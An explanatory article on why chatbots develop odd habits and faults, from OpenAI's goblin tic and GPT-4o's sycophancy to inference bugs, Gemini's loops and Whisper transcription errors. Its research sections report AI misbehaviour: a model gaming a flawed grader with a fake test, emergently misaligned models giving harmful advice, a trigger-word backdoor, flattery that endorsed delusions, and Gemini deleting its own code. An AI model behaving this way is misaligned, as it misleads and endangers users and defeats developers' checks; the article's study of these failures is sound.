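The goblins usually appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists some that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

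OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company did not find the rise especially alarming at the time.

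The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Some users complained that the word came up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. OpenAI investigated again and found that many of the mentions came from conversations in which the user had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

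Nerdy: 0.667 / 0.025 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 0.333 / 0.975 ≈ 0.34

Per response, Nerdy therefore produced about 78 times as many goblins as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt explains part of that gap. It told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy" and to use language playfully, which makes odd metaphors more likely even without special training. People who chose Nerdy may also have talked more about fantasy games. But mentions seemed to increase from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected its training was amplifying them.

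OpenAI used Codex to examine replies that models had written during training with reward signals, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the replies with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

Both groups of replies answered the same tasks, so a difference in subject can't explain the scores. The reward may still have favoured a playful style rather than the word, since a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. Either way, if a word keeps appearing in high-scoring replies, training makes that word more likely. OpenAI did not say how much higher the scores were.

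The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not obviously explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

For example, if 7.8% of Nerdy replies and 0.1% of other replies mentioned goblins, doubling both would give 15.6% and 0.2%, so users outside Nerdy would still see far fewer goblins. Training could produce similar relative increases by raising the score of "goblin" by the same amount in every context. Under the softmax formula, adding about 0.7 to a token's score roughly doubles its probability wherever that probability is small.

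### How rewarded replies became training data

OpenAI also describes how a habit can pass from one round of training to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies, some of which come from earlier models.

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the replies it writes during training.
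4. Developers use some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and becomes still more likely to use the word.

If 2% of the examples mention goblins, a model that imitates them accurately will mention goblins about 2% of the time, so imitation alone would tend to keep the habit at its existing level. The reward can make the habit more common, and training on the examples can then spread it to conversations where the reward never applied, especially if the examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI does not say whether the reused replies kept that prompt.

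The training data for GPT-5.5, the next model, contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, but it never launched with the Nerdy personality, so the Nerdy prompt could not have caused those mentions directly.

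### Why Codex needed an instruction about goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. If its users had switched to other personalities and then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI reports that mentions dropped in the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 and attributes this to the retirement.

The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples containing them. These changes could help future models, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tested it in Codex, they immediately noticed its mentions of goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt.

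OpenAI's system prompt for Codex forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives the full wording. People discovered the ban when OpenAI published code for Codex on GitHub. It appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, which quotes Ars Technica.

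An instruction like this can reduce the mentions without removing the learned habit. OpenAI published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction. Arena, a service that collects people's conversations with different chatbots, said it had no such instruction and so could see GPT-5.5 "run free". *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes this statement, which accompanied a chart of creature words in successive GPT models.

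The same post describes about an hour of tests in which basic single-message chats produced no goblins. This is consistent with Arena's data. If one reply in 500 contained a goblin, a tester who collected 50 replies would have about a 90% chance of seeing none (0.998⁵⁰), while a service with thousands of replies would have many.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured how often the words appeared, how much of the total came from Nerdy, which replies the reward favoured and how mentions changed during training. It also found the words in GPT-5.5's training data. It inferred from these results that the wider habit had spread from the Nerdy training, though it says only that "the evidence suggests" this.

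A more direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they received the Nerdy reward. OpenAI reports no such comparison. It also acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that by April 2026 some users had noticed it for at least a year. The reward may therefore have amplified an existing habit.

Before OpenAI published its explanation, several people guessed that human raters liked goblins. Mother Jones likewise attributes the success of playful replies to rankings by human evaluators. OpenAI blamed a reward signal but didn't say that people supplied its scores, so there is no good evidence that anyone involved liked goblins.

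### Testing the spread with small models

Researchers at Northeastern and Stanford have since tried to produce a similar habit under controlled conditions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary questions whose answers always mentioned a goblin. For example, the answer to a question about the time in Perth included some ancient goblin wisdom about clocks. They trained separate copies with different system prompts, then measured how often each copy mentioned goblins with its training prompt and with other prompts.

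When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen often mentioned goblins with other prompts too. It mentioned them in 56.0% of replies with the training prompt and 39.4% with others. When the training prompt instead described a nerdy, playful mentor, in words taken from OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly with that prompt. The mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than with other prompts.

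This result complicates OpenAI's account, because a distinctive personality kept the habit in place. But earlier training made a large difference in another test, where the researchers first taught the model the goblin habit without a system prompt and then trained it further with one of three prompts.

| Training | Goblin mentions with the later training prompt | Goblin mentions with other prompts |
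|---|---|---|
| With one of the three prompts only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without a system prompt, then with one of the three | 72.8% | 68.0% |

If OpenAI's reused examples lacked the Nerdy prompt, they could have taught the model that goblins belong in ordinary replies, much as the first stage of this test did. The reuse of replies would then explain more of the habit's spread than the original reward does. But the models in this test were much smaller than OpenAI's, and they learned the habit by imitating examples rather than through rewards.

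Zhao and colleagues also used rewards to train Qwen on coding problems. The automatic grader was flawed, and the model could satisfy it by writing its own meaningless test. After training, Qwen did this in 49.8% of replies with the training prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to cheat. A rewarded habit can therefore spread to other prompts even when training doesn't reuse replies, at least when the training prompt describes an ordinary programmer.

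The researchers propose that every model has a default persona, the manner it adopts without special instructions. Training that changes this persona affects many contexts, while training with a very different character may affect only that character. To test this idea, they averaged the model's hidden states across 10,000 web texts for each prompt and measured the distance from the average without a prompt. They defined distance as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two averages, so it is zero when both point in the same direction.

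One study compared 120 trained models, covering two base models, four habits and 15 prompts. The farther a prompt was from the default, the more the habit tended to be confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Its strength varied between habits, so distance from the default only roughly predicts what will spread.

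The same study tested a possible fix, a training penalty based on KL divergence that applied whenever the model's replies without a system prompt drifted from the original ones. With the penalty, Qwen mentioned goblins in 61.0% of replies with the helpful-assistant prompt but only 4.5% with other prompts. A provider might use a similar penalty to keep a personality's quirks out of conversations that don't use it, though the method would need testing on a large commercial model.

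### When narrow training changes unrelated answers

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

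The trained version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflicted with what its developers intended, to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, while the original gave none. When a user said they were bored, for example, the trained model suggested experimenting with old medicines. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, but weaker models showed almost no effect.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. To find out what caused it, they trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson. Neither group showed a similar effect. Since the requested insecure code was the same as in the original experiment, this suggests that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content.

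This broad misalignment is also different from a loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so, but didn't become broadly misaligned in the same way. Tests that use only forbidden requests could therefore miss a model that gives dangerous advice when someone says they are bored.

Other tests could miss the misalignment too. The researchers trained a model on number sequences with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, and found more misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as the training data. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a message contained a particular word, so a tester who never used that word would see nothing unusual.

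In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. The model's hidden states before the narrow training could help predict which answers would get worse. This suggests that existing connections in the model influence where a new habit spreads.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more direct evidence for such connections. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's hidden states that existed before the harmful training. Removing it throughout training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. In this experiment, the narrow training seems to have strengthened a character the model could already adopt.

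The evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation, and researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes rival explanations based on a hidden persona, the intent implied by the examples and the training process itself. It also warns that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when different judges score the same replies. None of these experiments shows that the goblins spread in the same way.

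### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

A reward can also cause trouble when it applies to every conversation from the start. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model began uncritically praising almost any idea users shared. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. Such excessive flattery or agreement is called sycophancy.

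OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Because the old model was still available, OpenAI could remove the fault much faster than it later removed the goblins.

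OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

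In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and feedback has the rest, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 0.77 to 0.63. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply scores higher whenever feedback has more than a third of the weight, even if the main reward still counts for more.

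OpenAI's tests missed the problem for related reasons. The new version generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. That was poor evidence against flattery, because people may like a model that tells them what they want to hear.

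Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat personality problems as a reason to delay a release. The goblin investigation shows that informal impressions are useful but limited. A researcher's observation led OpenAI to count how often the words appeared in November 2025, but the company did not find the cause until months later.

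The explanation for the flattery is also less certain than the one for the goblins. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. It said that ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring the old model showed that the update was responsible, but not which part of it mattered most.

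### Claude's advice to go to sleep

By May 2026, hundreds of people had reported on Reddit, over several months, that Claude told them to go to sleep in the middle of a session (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*). Nobody had publicly traced the habit to a cause. Claude sometimes repeated the advice, telling one person to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another user often got it at about 8:30 in the morning.

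Some people found the reminders thoughtful. Others suspected that Anthropic wanted to protect users' wellbeing or save computing power, but Quiroz-Gutierrez considered both explanations unlikely because Claude doesn't receive information about a person's usage. Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models, but he did not explain where it came from.

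Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that when Claude told users to sleep, it was repeating language from similar situations in its training data. Long personal conversations may resemble scenes in which one person tells another to get some rest. This is plausible because *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants can pick up traits from human characters in the stories used to train them, especially characters they resemble. The effect appeared in Kimi-K2.6 and, at lower rates, in GPT-4.1, but the paper doesn't show that Claude learned its sleep advice from fiction.

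Leo Derikiants, who runs an independent AI laboratory, suggested two other explanations to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hidden system prompt might encourage the advice, or Claude might produce closing phrases as a conversation nears the limit on how much text it can process. Models also tend to continue in the manner of their earlier replies, which could explain the repeated reminders but not the first one.

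McAllister's comment about future models suggests that Anthropic expected to fix the habit through training. The comment is weak evidence about the cause, because companies don't always fix a fault where it began. OpenAI, for example, put its instruction about goblins in a prompt, although that habit came from training.

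## Faults in the computation that picks each word

A well-trained chatbot with sensible instructions can still write nonsense if the computers running it make arithmetic errors. A trained model is a very large set of fixed numbers. To produce each token, the provider's software combines those numbers with others that represent the text so far, spreads the work over several chips, and picks a token from the resulting scores. An error in any of these steps can change the reply without changing the model.

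In the earlier example, three tokens had scores of 4, 2 and 1, and the first had a probability of about 84%. If a fault changed the last score from 1 to 5, the softmax formula would still work correctly, but it would give the third token 71% and the first only 26%.

### ChatGPT on 20 February 2024

On the evening of 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users in the United States began posting screenshots of replies that made no sense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) describes one in which ChatGPT recommended a jazz album and then repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. ChatGPT answered simple questions such as "what is a computer" with paragraphs of gibberish. Some replies switched to Spanish or Latin, and others contained invented words. One user wrote that a typical reply "starts off ok" and then becomes incoherent.

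Many of the replies were still partly grammatical. 404 Media quotes one that included "The 12th to the degree and the pool to the land". The words are ordinary and the phrases are almost well formed, but they are unrelated to each other.

The problem seemed to affect only GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. Reddit users guessed that OpenAI had changed the temperature. ChatGPT's website hides this setting, but developers can set it from 0 to 2 through OpenAI's API. One user described anything over 1.5 as "almost completely unstable".

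A high temperature was a reasonable guess. Suppose the right token scores 20 points higher than each of 200,000 others. At temperature 1, the others have a combined probability of about 0.04%. At 1.5, this rises to about 24%. At 2, it is about 90%, so nearly every word would be random unless the software excluded unlikely tokens.

OpenAI gave a different explanation the next day. A change meant to improve the user experience had introduced a bug in its inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). The kernels gave incorrect results with certain GPU configurations, so whether a user got nonsense may have depended on which machines handled the request.

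OpenAI also wrote that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens. Token numbers are only labels, so a number that is slightly off can stand for an unrelated word. OpenAI did not say what the change was, how many people it affected, or whether the kernels miscalculated the scores or chose wrongly from correct ones. Nobody could have told from a few screenshots whether the cause was a faulty kernel, which can rank an absurd token first, or a higher temperature, which leaves the tokens in the same order of likelihood.

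OpenAI posted its first status entry at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time, Gizmodo reported that week. Seven minutes later, the company said it had identified the problem, and about seven and a half hours after the first entry, it said ChatGPT was back to normal.

### Why one wrong token can spoil the rest

If a fault affects one token in a hundred at random, the first 20 tokens of a reply have an 82% chance of all being unaffected (0.99²⁰), and the first 500 have less than a 1% chance. Most replies would therefore start normally, but nearly all long ones would go wrong somewhere, which fits what users saw.

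One wrong token can also lead to more, because the model continues from its own text and cannot take a token back. A stray Spanish word makes more Spanish more likely. After a string such as "grasp-turn-tooth", which Popular Science found in one reply, hardly any continuation resembles the text the model learned from. The model may then spread probability over many tokens, so the next word can be almost as odd even if the software chooses it correctly.

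A single error does not necessarily throw the reply off course, because the sensible text around it still guides the words that follow. When errors recur every few words, there is less sensible text to guide the reply.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Anthropic published a much more detailed account of three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own software adjustments. An error on one kind of chip can therefore affect some customers while others get normal replies.

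| Fault | Dates | Models | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters appeared in replies | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| The software dropped the likeliest token | From 25 or 26 August; fixes on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

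The first fault occurred before the model began its reply, when software chose a server for the request. Some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up in preparation for letting the model take in up to a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse replies to short requests, though Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were distributed sent many more of them to the wrong servers, and the worst hour came two days later. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services were much less affected. On Amazon's, the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak.

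About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting even a small share of requests can affect many users because each person sends a lot of them. If each message had an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The risks were not independent, though, because after one message went to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. Some people therefore got several poor replies in a row, while others noticed nothing.

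The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might see Chinese characters or a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

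#### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so the software has to compare probabilities from several chips to find the most likely tokens.

The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. In the 16-bit format, numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 40.10% and 40.05% become the same number, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most likely could therefore identify different ones, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped from the choices.

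Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem. This exposed another bug, which the workaround had been hiding. The software found the most probable tokens with a faster, approximate method called approximate top-k. Engineers expected the method to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. But with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

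In the three-token example, dropping the first token leaves exponentials of 7.4 and 2.7, which add to 10.1. The second token's probability rises from about 11% to 73%, and the third's from 4% to 27%. If the second token is a near-synonym of the first, readers won't notice. The harm is greatest when the dropped token had almost all the probability, such as a closing bracket in a line of code or the second half of a name, because its replacement is probably wrong.

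The bug was also hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found users' complaints about Opus 3 consistent with it. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method and ran more of the steps in the 32-bit format, which slightly reduced efficiency.

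#### Why the tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic ran standard benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on small groups of users, but these checks did not catch the faults. A benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss a mistake that Claude has recovered from. Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on tests whose results varied a lot even without a fault.

Users had complained since early August, but at first their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Different faults then produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise with that day's change to its servers. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made examples of the faults harder to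 find.

The company promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a test could have caught the misdirected requests. It also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

### Replies that get stuck in a loop

A chatbot can also repeat itself endlessly even when every calculation is correct. Each repetition becomes part of the input and makes another one more likely, until the model gives nearly all the probability to repeating the same words.

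Google's Gemini produced the best-known examples in the summer of 2025. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) reports that in June an X user posted a reply in which Gemini called itself a fool that could "no longer be trusted", and that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. Another user had left Gemini working on a compiler in Cursor, a code editor. Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* reports that Gemini failed several times to fix a bug, and that its messages went from "cautiously optimistic" to predicting a "complete and total mental breakdown". It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, as PC Gamer (2025) also reported.

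A loop that long is likely only if each repetition is almost certain to lead to another. If each "I am a disgrace" led to another 95% of the time, only about 1% of loops would continue for 86 more repetitions. For half of them to continue that long, the probability of each further repetition would have to be about 99.2%.

On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, called the problem "an annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had already partly addressed it. Less than 1% could still mean thousands of replies in every million. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025) noted that Google gave no further details. "Looping" describes the symptom but doesn't explain why the loops began or why they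 consisted of self-reproach.

#### What starts a loop

Studies of other models give a plausible account of how such loops begin. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a reply as looping if it contained the same passage at least 20 times. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its replies, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose replies it had learned from, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of its replies to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its replies to the 20 easiest.

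Pipis and colleagues think that errors in learning are a key cause of repetition. Suppose that in the training examples, the next step of a solution follows 70% of the time and a restatement of something already known follows 30% of the time. If the model cannot distinguish the right next step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restatement, at 30%, is then the most likely option, and at temperature 0 the model chooses it every time. At a higher temperature, the model stops repeating itself more often, but it still produces many unnecessary words before reaching an answer.

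In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Models usually began looping whole sentences after they got stuck and made a burst of new attempts that began with words like "But" or "Wait". The sentences repeated the same ideas before they repeated the same words. Once the wording repeated, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero.

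The compiler session looks similar. Gemini could not fix a bug, made several new attempts and finally wrote identical sentences. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on only 5.3% of the 700 problems with its reasoning mode on and 7.4% with it off, and nearly all of those loops were strings of digits. Only about two of the 700 replies with reasoning on, and none with it off, repeated sentences in a loop, so the test hardly reproduced what Gemini's users saw.

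#### Where the self-reproach came from

The tone of the replies probably has a separate cause in training. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks that included unsolvable number puzzles, and rejected every answer. Another model then scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration or despair. Google's open model Gemma 27B scored at least 5 in over 70% of the eight-message conversations. Non-Google models scored that high less than 1% of the time. Gemini Flash also reproached itself but stayed coherent.

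To find the cause, the researchers compared three chat models with their base models by having each continue the same neutral opening of a reply. Gemma's base model wrote a highly frustrated continuation 2% of the time and its chat version 6%, while the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo, two open models from other developers, never did. Post-training apparently strengthened this tendency in Gemma and weakened it in the other two. A short round of further training on 280 pairs of replies then cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%.

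Some Gemini users had recommended encouraging the chatbot. When Soligo and colleagues added reassuring words to their messages, Gemma's average score in three-message conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more.

All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and they could not run the comparison on Gemini because outsiders have no access to its base model. The most likely explanation for the Gemini replies is that training made the model prone to this wording and a loop repeated it, but Google has confirmed only the loop.

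### Recognising a fault of this kind

In August 2026, Grok users got garbled replies that looked much like ChatGPT's in 2024. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* relays a TechCrunch report about someone who asked for a PDF and got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another user found that Grok's source links led to sites about reinforcement learning. The users who spoke to TechCrunch used a version called Grok Lite and first noticed the problem on Wednesday 19 August.

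TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault, and xAI did not answer its questions, according to *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article about the same report. The problem seemed limited to Grok's own website, and Grok's account on X kept working normally. The X account called the replies a "rare temporary generation glitch", which is weak evidence because it came from the chatbot itself. The symptoms are consistent with an error in the computation, but nobody outside xAI has established that one occurred.

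These faults usually make replies go wrong suddenly, for many people at once, and across unrelated subjects. A trained habit such as the goblins instead builds up from one model to the next. A bad line in a system prompt can also affect everyone overnight, but the replies then share a topic or manner, as Grok's did in May 2025. These signs are less clear when a fault affects few requests. Claude's first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so many users would have seen nothing wrong when others complained.

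Starting a new chat removes the garbled text from the model's input, so it can help even before the provider fixes the fault. It often worked for Grok's users, though some still got gibberish after several attempts.

An entry on the provider's status page is stronger evidence, but it may come late or never. OpenAI posted one on the evening the nonsense began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status report on Claude's faults, begins with an entry dated 9 September, about a month after the first fault began, though it mentions an incident opened the week before. While Grok was malfunctioning, its account on X told users that xAI's status page showed no incidents.

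## Answers to questions nobody asked

A chatbot can give a strange reply even when every calculation is correct, because its input is not what the user meant to send. A message can arrive empty, or a microphone can record the silence during a pause, a television, or a word that sounds like the assistant's name. The model continues whatever input the software supplies, so it usually still answers.

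### When ChatGPT seemed to write first

In September 2024, a Reddit user called SentuBill posted a conversation that ChatGPT appeared to have started by asking how the user's first week at high school had gone. SentuBill asked, "Did you just message me first?" ChatGPT replied that it had, because it wanted to check in. *ChatGPT user says AI bot initiated a conversation with him unprompted* (Reid, 2024) reports similar accounts from other people. One had asked ChatGPT about health symptoms, and the following week it asked how the symptoms were progressing.

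Some people thought the screenshot was a fake or a transcript of a voice conversation. SentuBill then shared a link to the chat, which showed that ChatGPT's message came first, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Did Message Users First, But It Won’t Anymore*. OpenAI told the news site Futurism that it had fixed the problem. It said the model had tried to answer a message that "didn't send properly and appeared blank", and had either given a generic response or drawn on ChatGPT's memory.

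This explanation fits how the software builds the model's input. Suppose ChatGPT's memory contains a note that the user is about to start high school. The input then consists of the system prompt, the note, an empty user turn and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The note is the only text about the user, so a question about school is a likely continuation. Without the note, the model would be more likely to offer a general greeting.

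OpenAI's statement does not explain why the messages arrived blank or how many people the fault affected, but it does show that ChatGPT's own explanation was wrong. When SentuBill asked about the first message, the model had no information about a failed delivery, only a conversation that began with its own question. "Yes, I did!" was a natural way to continue that conversation.

### Why a model fills an empty turn

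The software picks a token at every step, so the reply is empty only if the first token is the one that ends the model's turn. Developers have little reason to train an assistant on empty replies, so that token is probably very unlikely to come first. If its chance of coming first were 1%, about 99 out of 100 blank messages would get an answer.

A model can also write the user's message. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's open chat model, only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a question a user might ask. The researchers stopped it when it produced an end marker, then sent the question back as an ordinary message to get an answer. They repeated this to collect 4 million questions with their answers.

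More than half the questions generated by the larger of two Llama models were requests for information, and others were for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics. On some tasks, a base model trained on this material did about as well as Meta's own chat version, which had received far more post-training.

The method works because the model has learned what usually follows the marker. Xu and colleagues found that it worked even when developers had not trained the model to predict users' messages during post-training. They suggest that models still memorise something about the messages they receive as context, though they did not test this.

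Hidden instructions also influenced the questions. The model wrote mathematical questions when the system prompt described a mathematics assistant, and it wrote a question in Chinese when the prompt was in Chinese. ChatGPT's memory may have had a similar effect in 2024, when it was the most specific text in an otherwise empty conversation.

In *Magpie*, the model wrote as the user because the user's turn was still open. In the ChatGPT fault, the software had presumably closed the empty user turn and opened the assistant's, so the model wrote as the assistant. A model may also continue past the end of a normal reply if it omits the marker that ends its turn or the software fails to act on that marker. It can then invent a user message and answer it, so the user sees the assistant talking to itself.

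A model writing as the user can also switch back to writing as the assistant. This sometimes happened when Xu and colleagues extended their method to longer conversations, especially in the smaller version of the model. They added a system prompt to keep the model in the user's role.

OpenAI has since turned this ability into a feature of Codex. From 9 October 2026, a trial version offered some subscribers a prediction of their next message, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The prediction may appear in the message box after Codex replies. The user can press Tab to accept it but still has to send it. Predictions are on by default, so users who have not read about the feature may wonder why the box contains words they did not type.

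### How speech recognition invents sentences

Voice assistants can also introduce errors when they transcribe speech. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice used one model to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to turn the reply into speech. If the first model produces a sentence that nobody spoke, the language model receives it as the user's message. The reply may then fit the transcript but make no sense to the person who was speaking.

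The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 short recordings of interviews in English. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes speaking difficult. The others had no speech impairment.

The researchers noticed that invented text tended to change each time Whisper processed a recording, so they ran all the recordings through it in both April and May 2023 and looked for differences. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper got this roughly right both times but then added cooking instructions, first about softened butter in a mixing bowl and then about dipping sticks in egg wash.

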